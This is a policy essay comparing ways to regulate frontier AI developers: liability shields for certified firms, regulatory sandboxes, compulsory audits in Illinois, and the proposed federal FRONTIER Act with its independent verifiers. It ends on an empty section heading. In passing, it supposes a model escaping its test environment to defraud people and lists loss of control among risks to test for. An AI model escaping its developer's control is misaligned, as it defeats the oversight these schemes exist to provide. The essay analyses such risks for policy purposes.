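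In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, a worldwide system of chip controls. The rule divided the data centre programme's status into two types and limited where approved firms could put their computing power. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, lists possible replacements, from a stricter global licensing regime to targeted controls on places where smuggling is common. The programme's standing in 2026 remains unclear, so an operator cannot safely plan a data centre around it.

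### Federal reports in place of state ones, and sandboxes

California can let AI developers meet a state reporting duty by following a federal rule instead. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers of the most capable models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, generally within 15 days. The office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rule, and the state treats it as complying with the reporting duty for as long as it does so.

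The federal rule doesn't have to require any report to California, so the state could stop receiving direct notice of incidents. California can still punish a developer that breaks the federal rule after making the declaration, because doing so also violates state law. The office must revoke a designation if the federal rule no longer qualifies. The exemption covers only incident reports, so the developer must still publish a safety framework.

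Texas and Utah temporarily ease requirements for firms that agree to test AI under supervision, an arrangement called a regulatory sandbox. In Texas, a firm applies to the state's Department of Information Resources with a description of its system, the benefits and risks it expects, and its plans for reducing those risks. If accepted, the firm may test the system for up to 36 months without some of the licences or approvals that state law would otherwise require. It reports every quarter on the system's performance and on feedback from the people affected. The state cannot waive the prohibitions in H.B. 149 itself, and it can remove a firm whose test endangers the public.

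Utah negotiates with each firm. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can sign an agreement that reduces fines during a test or gives the firm time to fix a violation before any penalty, in exchange for safeguards and reporting. In January 2026 the state announced such an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews some prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. Officials can fit each agreement's conditions to the danger, but similar firms may get different terms.

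The EU requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox running by 2 August 2027. A firm that follows its agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith will not face fines under the AI Act for what happens in the sandbox, though it remains liable to anyone it harms. In all three places, the regulator learns more about the participating firms than it would from ordinary compliance, and can end the test early. But these firms are a small number of volunteers, and they may be more careful than the rest of the industry.

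### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, created a process that resembles an exemption but offers firms very little. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told officials to design a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, a developer can ask for that decision and give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it. The developer can also work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so they can better secure critical infrastructure.

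A cooperating firm gets no legal protection under the order. The Federal Register text bars reading the framework as authority for mandatory licensing, so there is no licence from which a firm could be exempt. The order also creates no right or benefit enforceable in court. It doesn't guarantee that a developer may release a model after 30 days, or that another agency won't act against the firm. The framework might offer more, but the administration finalised it in August and did not publish it, according to CBS News' September article *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

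The most likely gain is commercial. Tillipman (2026), in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer*, argues that participation will become a credential in federal procurement. Officials who buy AI systems generally cannot test a model's cyber capabilities themselves, and they don't want to choose a model that later causes a major incident. An agency could therefore score a supplier higher if its model had been through the government's process. Other federal programmes have followed this path. FedRAMP began as guidance on cloud security but soon became a practical requirement for selling cloud services to the government, and Congress later wrote it into law.

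This was a prediction made before the framework existed. Tillipman also cautions that the label "covered" indicates risk, not approval. The NSA can apply the label without the developer's consent, and the developer has no right under the order to see the assessment or challenge it.

Influence over early access is another possible benefit, though perhaps a small one. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, reported in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Becoming a trusted partner appeals to companies that use these models, but The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes a programme whose workings are unclear to outsiders.

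Some critics think firms cooperate mainly to avoid punishment. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, forcing the company to withdraw them from public use. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a general release. Adam Conner describes these events together as the functional equivalent of licensing, both in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article in Lawfare (Conner, 2026). These are not independent assessments, although he notes in the first that experts across the political spectrum have used the term.

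The description fits OpenAI's experience well. The company wanted to release a model, held back when the government asked, and went ahead once officials approved. The description is less accurate about the law. Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully have imposed a permit system without a statute, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. The action against Anthropic used export powers, which do rest on a statute, but Congress did not design them to decide when an American company may offer a model at home.

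Anthropic's case also suggests that cooperating with the government does not protect a firm from restrictions. The company had let a Commerce Department office evaluate its models under a 2024 agreement, and it had praised the order. Neither prevented the export controls, which remained until 1 July. The framework was still two months from completion, so any protection it offers is untested in a similar case. But a firm that joins now has no published commitment it can cite if the government restricts its next model.

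Under the other exemptions, a regulator gives up some information or control in return for a firm's compliance. Here the government gives up almost nothing and gains early access to the model, but the public has lost information. The Commerce Department's office had completed more than 40 assessments of AI models by May 2026. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Tillipman cites, officials told the office to stop publishing reports on its assessments while agencies carried out the order.

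Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework does not cover open models, which anyone can download. That spares their developers a review, but it may also deny them the credential that Tillipman expects federal buyers to value. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds that the administration largely left open-source developers out when it previewed the framework, while the big companies have read it. A small developer would therefore have to learn what the government's standard requires before trying to meet it.

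## The case for trading legal protection for verified safety

The June 2026 order calls for developers to cooperate but includes no benefit for them in return. In the 2025 paper *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, policy researcher Dean Ball had proposed a more explicit bargain, under which developers would accept regular outside checks in exchange for a defined protection from lawsuits. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored California's SB 813, and the bill's first draft took a similar approach.

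### The terms of the bargain

In Ball's scheme, a legislature first creates a commission to license private governance bodies. The commission decides whether an applicant has the technical skill to carry out its plans and is independent of the AI industry. It can investigate a body and revoke its licence, but has no broad power to write rules.

Each licensed body publishes its own safety and security standards, which should demand more than the reasonable care that negligence law requires. A developer can choose any of these bodies, or none. If it joins one, the body audits it every year and certifies that it meets the standards. While the certificate lasts, nobody can sue the developer in tort over harm caused by someone else's misuse of its models.

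If a criminal used a certified model to empty thousands of bank accounts, the victims could sue the criminal, who might be impossible to find or have no money. They could sue the developer if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, but not just for having weak safeguards. A developer would also remain liable if a model escaped from its test environment and defrauded people. Ball left self-driving cars out of the scheme because he thinks existing law handles them reasonably well.

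A developer can lose its protection by breaking the standards, but also through no fault of its own. If the commission finds that a governance body has been negligent, for example by ignoring breaches, it can revoke that body's licence, and every developer the body certified loses protection at once. Ball calls this a blunt instrument. The rule is meant to stop developers from all choosing the most lenient body, since each one's protection would depend on how well that body supervised the others.

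Ball limits the protection to misuse because he sees AI as a platform technology. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and nobody expects a power company to pay for crimes committed with electricity. But a model may write the fraudster's words, not just carry them as a phone line does, and its developer can train it to refuse. Ball also acknowledges that many platform industries are among the most heavily regulated in America. Those industries' protection came with compulsory rules, while the rules for AI developers would be voluntary.

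### Public goals, private regulators

Ball took the idea of competing private regulators largely from Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic. In their model, the government sets the required outcome, either as a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or as a broader principle. Private regulators work out how to achieve it, and the government licenses those that can show their methods work. Every firm in the field must hire a licensed regulator.

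The regulators compete on cost and efficiency but are not supposed to compete on safety, because each must achieve the outcome the government sets to keep its licence. A regulator of self-driving cars might demand the vehicles' data and use machine learning to detect driving that raises the risk of accidents. The government would track accidents among each regulator's clients and could suspend the regulator's licence if their cars crashed too often. Firms must take part, so the model doesn't need a liability shield to attract them.

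Under Fathom's current proposal, described in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, government sets outcome-based standards, licensed organisations compete to verify that AI systems meet them, and companies opt in to earn a trusted signal and "legal clarity". Fathom emphasises that the builder, the tester and the standard-setter are separate entities. In the first draft of SB 813, by contrast, the certifying bodies would have written the standards as well as tested against them.

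Fathom says that philanthropists fund it and that it takes no money from corporations. But it had a stake in the bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee reported that Fathom hoped to become a certifying body and thought only a handful of organisations would qualify.

### Standards that can change quickly

Supporters argue that private bodies can revise a standard faster than a legislature can amend a statute. Ball points to laws that identify advanced models by size or computing power. Many of these thresholds would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which owed their abilities to a later stage of training that legislators had not anticipated. Senator McNerney made the same argument when he introduced SB 813. In his office's 2025 press release, *McNerney Introduces Bill to Establish Safety Standards for Artificial Intelligence*, he said that independent experts could adapt "more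 nimbly" than the state legislature.

A specialised public agency could also move faster than a legislature, but Ball doubts that Congress would pay for a good one. The Commerce Department bureau that enforces chip export controls has had bipartisan support but lacks money and relies on outdated computer systems. Ball also expects doctors, lawyers, teachers and other professionals to lobby a single AI regulator for rules that protect their jobs.

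The state still has to know whether a private standard is any good. SB 813 originally gave this task to the attorney general, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee reported doubts about whether that office had the resources or technical knowledge. TechNet asked why California needed new organisations when established bodies such as ISO already write technical standards. A private body that can change a standard in a week can also use that speed to weaken it.

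Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would need more technical experts of their own. But they argue that the government's job would become smaller, because an agency would oversee perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies, and would check their results instead of prescribing their methods.

This answer is good where results are easy to measure, as with car accidents, but weaker for rare disasters. In Hadfield and Clark's example of biological weapons, the required outcome is "high confidence" that a model would not help terrorists make certain toxins, and a panel of government experts decides what that means. The panel would have to make many of the technical judgements that the market was supposed to supply. Ball's scheme has no measured outcomes at first, though he suggests lawmakers could add numerical targets as data on harm accumulate.

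### The argument from legal certainty

Nobody yet knows how much care a court would expect from developers of the most advanced AI. Ball worries that judges and juries with no expertise will set the first real standards, in whatever cases happen to reach them. Few cases will get that far because most tort cases are dismissed or settled, and those that go to trial can produce very different awards for similar injuries. He argues that one bad ruling could set the American industry back by more than a month while it is competing with China.

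Ball also cites the insurance crisis of the 1980s, which he attributes to the uncertainty of the tort system. Makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment, day-care providers, and even towns found liability insurance unaffordable or impossible to buy. With a certificate, a developer would know its legal position before it released a model. Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, a commentary from a free-market think tank, welcomed the bill partly for this predictability.

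The Consumer Attorneys of California thought courts could already take a good private standard into account. The group told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that people whom a poor standard failed to protect should not lose their claims as well. On this view, the developer gains certainty by passing the risk to others. In the bank fraud, the developer would know that it owed nothing, and the victims would bear whatever the criminal could not repay.

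Ball replies that the tort system doesn't serve victims well either. By his figures, only about half of the money it awards reaches them, and the rest goes to lawyers and administration. The federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which pays people outside the ordinary courts, delivers about 85 per cent. But the vaccine programme works because it has money to pay out, and Ball's proposal has no compensation fund, so his figures support replacing lawsuits with a fund more than with a certificate.

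It is also unclear how much certainty a certificate would provide. Even the California Chamber of Commerce complained that the 2025 bill left terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm" undefined. Ball's safeguards also create some uncertainty, because a claimant can still allege gross negligence and a careful developer can lose its protection if its governance body supervised another client badly. Removing these safeguards would make the protection more predictable but easier to abuse. With them in place, a developer would at least know before release what an approved body expected of it.

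### Software as evidence of compliance

AI might make compliance cheaper and easier to prove. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a 2026 paper from the Institute for Law & AI, O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI systems to take over many compliance tasks, such as evaluating models, compiling reports and watching for security incidents. Regulators could approve particular tools, and a firm that used one properly would get some legal benefit.

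The paper suggests three benefits for the firm, from weakest to strongest. Regulators might inspect the firm less often or less intrusively. In an enforcement action, the firm might get a rebuttable presumption that it had complied while using the tool. Or a statute could make proper use of the tool conclusive evidence of reasonable care, which would block negligence suits.

Cheap compliance would help small developers most, since large ones can already afford compliance departments. The danger is that compliance software may be best at producing documents, so a firm could comply only on paper at almost no cost. O'Keefe and Frazier would therefore deny protection to firms that mislead or manipulate the software. They also want regulators to be confident that an approved tool delivers the intended safety in real use, and they note that some checks, such as certain tests by human experts, inherently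 cannot be automated.

Even a very good tool makes mistakes, so the strength of the legal benefit matters. In a separate proposal, O'Keefe and Frazier sketch a law covering AI models that could help someone engineer a pathogen. It would take effect only once a tool could identify such models for $10,000 or less each, with error rates of no more than 1 per cent. If a tool that accurate decided who got legal protection, it could still wrongly clear one in every hundred dangerous models. An inspector or a court might catch the mistake later if the benefit were only lighter inspection, but if the tool's approval were conclusive, the model's victims could not sue for negligence.

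### What legislatures are willing to pass

Some supporters would prefer a mandate but don't expect to get one. Arbel (2026) argues in *Catalytic Regulation* that American politicians see AI mainly as a race with China and that the technology lobby resists even modest rules. Rewards such as tax credits and purchasing preferences are easier to pass because they impose no compliance costs.

Fathom (2026) reports that Virginia's legislature passed a law on IVOs by 84 to 14 in one chamber and 40 to 0 in the other, and that Connecticut's legislature then approved a voluntary pilot.

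These votes show that voluntary verification is popular, but they don't establish support for lifting liability. Virginia's law only tells a state commission to evaluate the idea. In California, consumer lawyers and the technology industry opposed the draft with the strongest protection, and the bill passed only after it had lost any special protection. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's co-founder, had told Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) that the next version would change the type of protection companies received. It did, but liability protection was the hardest part of the proposal to enact.

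A mandate may also be more likely than it was. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that Anthropic, which in 2024 wanted to develop outside testing gradually, now wants the law to require it. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory third-party tests of the most powerful models, with power to block the release of those that fail. But one company's support doesn't mean Congress would pass such a law.

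Arbel sees rewards as preparation for stricter rules. Practices that firms adopt for a reward could become the measure of reasonable care in negligence cases, and legislators could later make them compulsory. The Reason Foundation fears something similar, warning that SB 813 could create premature expectations about regulation and give coercive power to bodies that are supposed to be voluntary. It cites FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers, which lost a federal appeals court case in 2024 over its power to expel a firm without adequate government oversight.

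### Paying for checks that firms would skip

Many safety checks cost the developer money but mostly benefit other people. Ball's examples include searching training data for security vulnerabilities and monitoring how customers use a model. In the bank fraud, the developer would pay for monitoring that mostly benefits the account holders. Ball adds that developers hesitate to share safety information with each other because they fear antitrust investigations, and that a governance body could act as a go-between.

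Even rich companies may need an incentive to invest in safety. Arbel recalls that OpenAI publicly committed 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured to a safety team, but gave the team only 1 to 2 per cent. The company had the resources to do more but chose to use them elsewhere. As a parallel, Arbel cites the US Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies tax credits for work on rare diseases they had largely ignored. Regulators approved hundreds of new treatments in the following decades.

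The California Senate Judiciary Committee thought that immunity would instead weaken the incentive to make AI safer. A developer that can be sued has a reason to deal with any danger it notices, but a certified developer would have "little economic reason" to deal with dangers that aren't on the certifier's list. The committee also suggested that developers might seek certification without a legal reward, since customers and government buyers would trust a certified product more.

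Ball responds that the list should demand more than ordinary care, and that annual audits and the threat of losing protection would keep developers attentive. That could work if the standard is demanding enough, but developers will accept a demanding standard only if they expect to lose lawsuits without the protection. Ball thinks courts are a poor place to deal with misuse. If courts came to agree and dismissed misuse claims, the protection would be worth very little and few developers would pay for the checks.

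Arbel's rewards avoid this problem because they don't depend on liability. He proposes tax credits for research and for customers who buy certified AI, preference in government contracts, and a presidential medal for safety work. Firms might game the credits, particularly since scores on many safety tests rise as models become generally more capable. Arbel responds that audits would help and that rich companies would be irrational to devise elaborate schemes for a modest subsidy. But a company could game the credits just by relabeling work it was already doing, so the audits would have to be good. When audits fail, taxpayers bear the loss, and they can bear it more easily than one injured person can.

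### How much liability to lift

Supporters agree far more about outside verification than about how much legal protection firms should get in return. Hadfield and Clark's market could operate without removing any liability, although Hadfield praised SB 813 at its launch, when the bill still offered near-total immunity. Ball prefers full protection against misuse claims but would accept a presumption of reasonable care, although he admits that some firms might not join for the weaker protection.

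The first draft of SB 813 went well beyond Ball's proposal, because its defence also covered failures of the AI system itself and excluded only intentional misconduct. A coalition of advocacy groups told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that a developer could recklessly cut corners and escape liability even if an armed drone running its software accidentally brought down an airliner. This objection doesn't apply to Ball's proposal, which would not protect a reckless developer. But his proposal would still protect a developer whose ordinary carelessness made a fraud possible, and the committee mainly argued that developers should be liable for ordinary carelessness.

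By 2026 the California campaign was making its case without legal protection for developers. In his 2025 statement to the Senate committee, McNerney promised high standards without "endless red tape" for developers. He repeated most of that statement to the Assembly in July 2026 but left out the promise. After the bill passed, ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* described the bill's purpose as providing outside tests so that the public need not rely solely on developers' own.

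Under the enacted law, a developer that hires an auditor may gain public trust and gets evidence it can show a jury. Legislators elsewhere will have little reason to offer immunity if many developers seek verification on those terms, but Ball will have a stronger case for a larger reward if hardly any do.

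## The case for keeping liability or making audits compulsory

The advocacy groups that opposed California's SB 813 in 2025 saw no need to offer AI developers a liability shield in exchange for their cooperation. They told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that the best option was to regulate developers like makers of other products that can do serious harm. The committee relied more on negligence law. Critics of exemptions are still divided between those who mainly want to preserve full liability and those who want the law to require outside checks.

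### Why a certified firm might stop looking

Negligence law judges a firm by what it should have known as well as what it knew. If the fleet company in the pedestrian case had never tested its cars at night, the family could argue that a reasonable company would have done so. The committee warned that the first draft of SB 813 would instead discourage companies from looking for faults. Only intentional misconduct removed the protection, so a company that ran the tests and found a fault would have created evidence against itself, while one that never looked could hardly have intended the result.

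The committee also feared a "check-the-box" approach to safety, and it contrasted SB 813 with the vetoed SB 1047, which would have required minimum precautions. Under SB 813, no court could demand more care than the certifier had.

A ceiling does the most damage when the certifier has missed something. The certifier might test a companion chatbot for sexual content and bad medical advice, but not for how it responds to a despairing user over several weeks. If the chatbot encouraged that user to commit suicide, the family would have had no claim under the draft, even though another bill before the same committee would have given them one. The advocacy groups added that a developer would have kept its defence while the certifier was withdrawing the certificate.

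A group of academics and civil society experts who supported the bill expected its standards to make companies deal with "known, foreseeable risks". Negligence law doesn't cover unforeseeable harm either, so the two sides disagree only about dangers that a careful developer could have foreseen but the certifier had not yet listed. There will be fewer of these if certifiers revise their lists quickly.

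The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that courts already weigh compliance. If so, a careful developer loses little without immunity, and the developer that most needs an automatic defence is the one whose precautions would not persuade a jury. This is a good argument against immunity, though a careful developer would still face the cost of a trial and the risk that the jury gets it wrong.

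### When nobody knows the right precautions

Three weeks before the SB 813 hearing, Weil and Arnold (2025) made a more general case for liability in *Liability and Insurance Comments*, addressed to the group of experts advising California on frontier models. They argue that rules that apply before any harm occurs require officials to decide now which precautions are worth their cost, and officials may choose badly while best practices are still forming. Liability leaves the choice to the company, which usually knows its own systems best. The company pays only if harm occurs, and pays more if the harm is worse. A court then judges its conduct with more information than anyone had beforehand.

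Liability also requires less political agreement. People who think AI is harmless and people who think it is very dangerous can support the same rule, because a developer pays only if its systems hurt someone.

A safe harbour gives up these advantages because the state must decide in advance which measures are enough. In its summary of the comments, the Institute for Law & AI (2025) calls this "a risky bet" while the size of the risks is uncertain and nobody has identified robust ways to reduce them. If the state is wrong, protected developers have little reason to do more, and their victims bear the loss. Weil and Arnold add that lawmakers have rarely granted safe harbours for measures as light as transparency and outside verification.

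Weil and Arnold compare liability to a carbon price. Climate science has been reasonably clear for decades, but it did not by itself make fuel companies and their customers pay for the damage, whereas a carbon price would. Nobody can tax AI risk in the same way because nobody can measure it beforehand, so Weil and Arnold would make developers pay for harm after it happens. Insurance doesn't solve the problem by itself, because an insurer has a reason to charge a reckless developer more only if it expects to pay claims on that developer's behalf. If the law removed those claims, premiums would stop tracking risk.

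Weil and Arnold are open to limiting liability in some cases. A business that buys an AI system can negotiate over who pays for its failures, and they would give such contracts wide latitude. A pedestrian has no such contract, so the case for liability is much stronger. They also accept that there may be reasons to limit liability in fields like healthcare, where injuries are common even when everyone takes care and courts may therefore blame careful firms. This lends some support to the RISE Act, which covers doctors' use of AI, but doesn't support a liability shield for driving software.

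### Harm that victims cannot trace or firms cannot pay for

Liability deters a developer only to the extent that the developer expects to pay. Weil and Arnold think people will generally be able to trace an AI harm to a particular system, unlike damage from carbon emissions. That should be true of a car crash, but it is less likely in the bank fraud described earlier. The criminals could have used any of several models, including one running on their own computer, and the victims might see only the emails. A rejected job applicant may never learn that software was involved. If victims could trace only a fifth of the harm, a developer would expect to pay for only a fifth of it. Weil and Arnold favour transparency rules partly because better records would make lawsuits more efficient.

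Liability is also limited by the developer's wealth. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $2 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $200 million a year. If the developer is worth $100 billion, it can lose at most that amount, so its expected loss is only $10 million a year. A precaution that removed the danger for $50 million a year would be well worth it for society, but it would cost the company's shareholders more than it saved them.

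Liability can't make a developer pay for a disaster that costs more than the developer has. This is a problem for Weil and Arnold, who consider the case for liability particularly strong for extreme risks because regulators know least about how to prevent them. Weil has proposed a partial remedy elsewhere. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages to reflect that catastrophe. The remedy works only if smaller accidents come first and courts recognise them as warnings.

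These gaps are reasons to supplement liability. They don't justify a liability shield, which would weaken an incentive that is already too small. ARI, a policy group that studied liability for autonomous AI, likewise called for more research into combining approaches in *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025). California has put more weight on reporting. Schwarcz and Wolff point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that the state's 2025 transparency act, unlike the vetoed SB 1047, does not focus on making companies liable for harm.

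### Tests before release

Aircraft makers remain liable for crashes, but they also need government approval before an aircraft carries passengers. Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, bases its proposal for compulsory AI tests on aviation. A qualified outside body would have to test each of the most powerful models for its ability to assist cyberattacks and help with biological weapons, for loss of control, and for automated research that could worsen the other dangers. The government could block or reverse a release. A public agency or government-supervised private bodies could run the tests, so the plan could include a market like Hadfield and Clark's.

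Amodei previously argued for less regulation. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 the risks were too unclear for detailed rules, which might have imposed pointless work while missing the main dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made developers disclose their safety practices. Amodei changed his position after Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's models, showed how serious the risk to cybersecurity had become. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a shorter page with the same title, the model found thousands of severe vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser.

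Weil and Arnold wrote 14 months earlier, and the disagreement now depends largely on whether testers know what to look for. Testers can check whether a model breaks into a copy of a bank's network. Estimating how likely a model is to escape its developer's control is much harder, and a compulsory test for that risk could reassure people without good reason. Amodei's case is therefore stronger for some of his four risks than for others.

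He doesn't ask for legal protection in return. Anthropic (2026) published a detailed framework alongside the essay and argued that compliance with a federal regime "should not itself confer immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability". Anthropic has thus proposed a regime in which it would have to pay for the tests and remain liable. It has an interest in such a regime, because large developers can afford testing more easily than smaller rivals. But its proposal would exempt developers with less than $500 million a year in AI revenue unless they spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

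Supporters of compulsory tests must also worry about officials misusing the power to block a model. Anthropic's framework offers legislators several possible safeguards. For example, an agency might have to go to court before restricting a model, or it might be allowed to act only on specified violations, not on its own assessment of the risk.

### Illinois makes audits compulsory

On 6 July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a law firm memo by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), the act's strictest requirements apply to companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From January 2028 such a company must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic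 risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property in one incident. It must also follow the framework and hire an outside auditor every year.

The auditor reports on whether the company has substantially complied with the act, explains any failures and recommends improvements. Within 30 days the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the state.

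Illinois made audits compulsory without giving developers a liability shield in return, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers. This weakens the claim that legislators can get outside checks only by offering protection from lawsuits. It does not yet show that compulsory audits work, since the first are more than a year away.

The penalties are modest. Only the state attorney general can enforce the act, and a large developer faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, $3 million is 0.03 per cent of revenue. A company may hire an auditor more to avoid bad publicity than to avoid the fine. Anthropic's framework would instead make penalties rise with a developer's worldwide revenue.

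Compulsory audits can also produce paperwork rather than safety. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version of the bill, shows that the company sets its own thresholds for when a model could be dangerous. One developer might promise extra safeguards as soon as a model gives a novice useful help in making a pathogen. Another might promise them only when the model can guide the whole project. If both kept their promises, both could pass the audit, although the second had promised much less.

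Amodei writes that when a company commits itself to a fixed list of requirements, those that matter very little can easily take up 95 per cent of its compliance effort, while some of the largest risks are missing from the list. He admits that Anthropic has had this problem with its own voluntary safety policy. Anthropic could revise that policy more easily than a legislature could revise a statute. The 95 per cent figure is an illustration from experience, not a measurement, but Amodei offers it even though he favours compulsory rules.

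One remedy is to have an outside evaluator judge the safeguards themselves. Under Anthropic's framework, an independent evaluator would state in a published review whether it disagrees with the developer's assessment of each risk. The second developer in the pathogen example could then no longer pass just by following its own weak policy. But its evaluator would need to understand the subject well enough to disagree, and Anthropic concedes that independent evaluation is still an immature field.

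Even so, a bad compulsory audit does less damage than a bad certificate that blocks lawsuits. Such an audit may waste the developer's money and give the public false confidence, but in Illinois, people injured by a poorly audited model can still sue.

### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), proposed in the U.S. House in July 2026, would create a national system with two separate checks. An auditor would assess whether a developer followed its own framework. For the largest developers, an independent verification organization (IVO) licensed by the Commerce Department would also judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

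The bill sorts developers into three tiers by computing power, revenue and spending. Each tier has all the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who qualifies | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over the previous three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; report risks from internal use, normally every three months |
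| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development over the same period | Hire an IVO to assess the safeguards at least every six months |

An IVO would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the likelihood and size of each. If it found a weakness, it would recommend corrections. The developer would have 14 days to explain what it had done or planned to do, and the IVO would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether that was adequate. If new information overturned an earlier finding, the IVO would have to tell the government within a week of reaching that conclusion.

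This addresses paper compliance better than Illinois's audit does, but the test is very loose. Two competent assessors could agree on everything a model can do and still disagree about whether its benefits outweigh a small chance of a pandemic. The bill also doesn't expressly require a developer to make the corrections, though Commerce Department regulations could specify when it must.

A developer that breaks its duties to publish, report or submit to checks could face a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. Each day of a continuing violation counts separately, so fines could reach $365 million in a year, far more than a company would risk in Illinois. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary could suspend its development or use. Breaking that order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who broke it wilfully could go to prison.

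### What developers and verifiers would get from Congress

The FRONTIER Act would free AI developers from some state laws, but not from ordinary injury claims. States could no longer impose new duties on developers concerning catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* names California's transparency act, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. The word "new" could be disputed in court, since all three laws already exist.

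This is a trade between governments, in which the federal government adds duties and the states lose the power to impose their own. A developer would escape the state rules whether or not it obeyed the federal ones, so the relief does not reward good conduct. The two sets of rules also don't cover the same companies. A developer with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent $800 million on AI over three years could need an audit in Illinois but not under the federal bill. Another with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending would need a federal audit but not one in Illinois.

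Another gap arises because the bill does not delay its override of state laws but would give large developers at least a year to publish their frameworks and get their first audits. For much of that year, California might be unable to enforce duties that already apply there, while no equivalent federal duty would be in force.

The FRONTIER Act's federal rules are stricter on some points than the state rules they would replace. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* treats the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. Under the FRONTIER Act, the theft alone would count. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive reports and sue developers for breaking the federal rules.

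Anthropic had argued a month earlier that Congress should override state law only with a regime at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. The bill is weaker than that framework in at least one respect, because it covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times Anthropic's threshold. The Commerce Department could raise the bill's threshold but not lower it, although Anthropic expects developers may later need less computing power to train a dangerous model.

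The bill would also give developers some protection from the federal government. To restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, officials would have to use the new emergency procedure rather than export controls like those the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June. A first order would last at most 45 days. A longer order would require written findings, and a court could review it.

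The pedestrian's family would keep its claim, because the bill preserves state laws, such as negligence law, that don't single out AI developers. States could also continue to regulate how businesses use AI, protect children from it and decide which systems their own agencies buy. SB 813's rule on evidence would probably survive too, since it doesn't require developers to do anything.

The bill's only true liability shield protects the verifiers. Nobody could sue a licensed verifier for losses from a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless the verifier's wilful misconduct had killed or seriously injured someone. Even then, the claimant would need clear and convincing evidence, and a verifier that had acted in line with its legal obligations could not be found to have committed wilful misconduct. The bill takes its definition of that term from the federal law that shields makers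 of pandemic vaccines and drugs. The verifiers' shield is itself an exemption that depends on compliance, and the main condition is holding a government licence.

There is a reasonable case for some protection, because a small testing organisation could never pay for a billion-dollar disaster, and few would apply for a licence if one mistake could bankrupt them. But the California committee's objection to certified developers also applies here, because an IVO that cannot lose a lawsuit has less reason to check carefully. The IVO could lose its licence for poor work, and victims could still sue the developer. However, if a cyberattack destroyed $2 billion of property without injuring anyone, the owners could recover nothing from the IVO, even if it had deliberately hidden the weakness that made the attack possible.

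## How an exemption changes what a firm does

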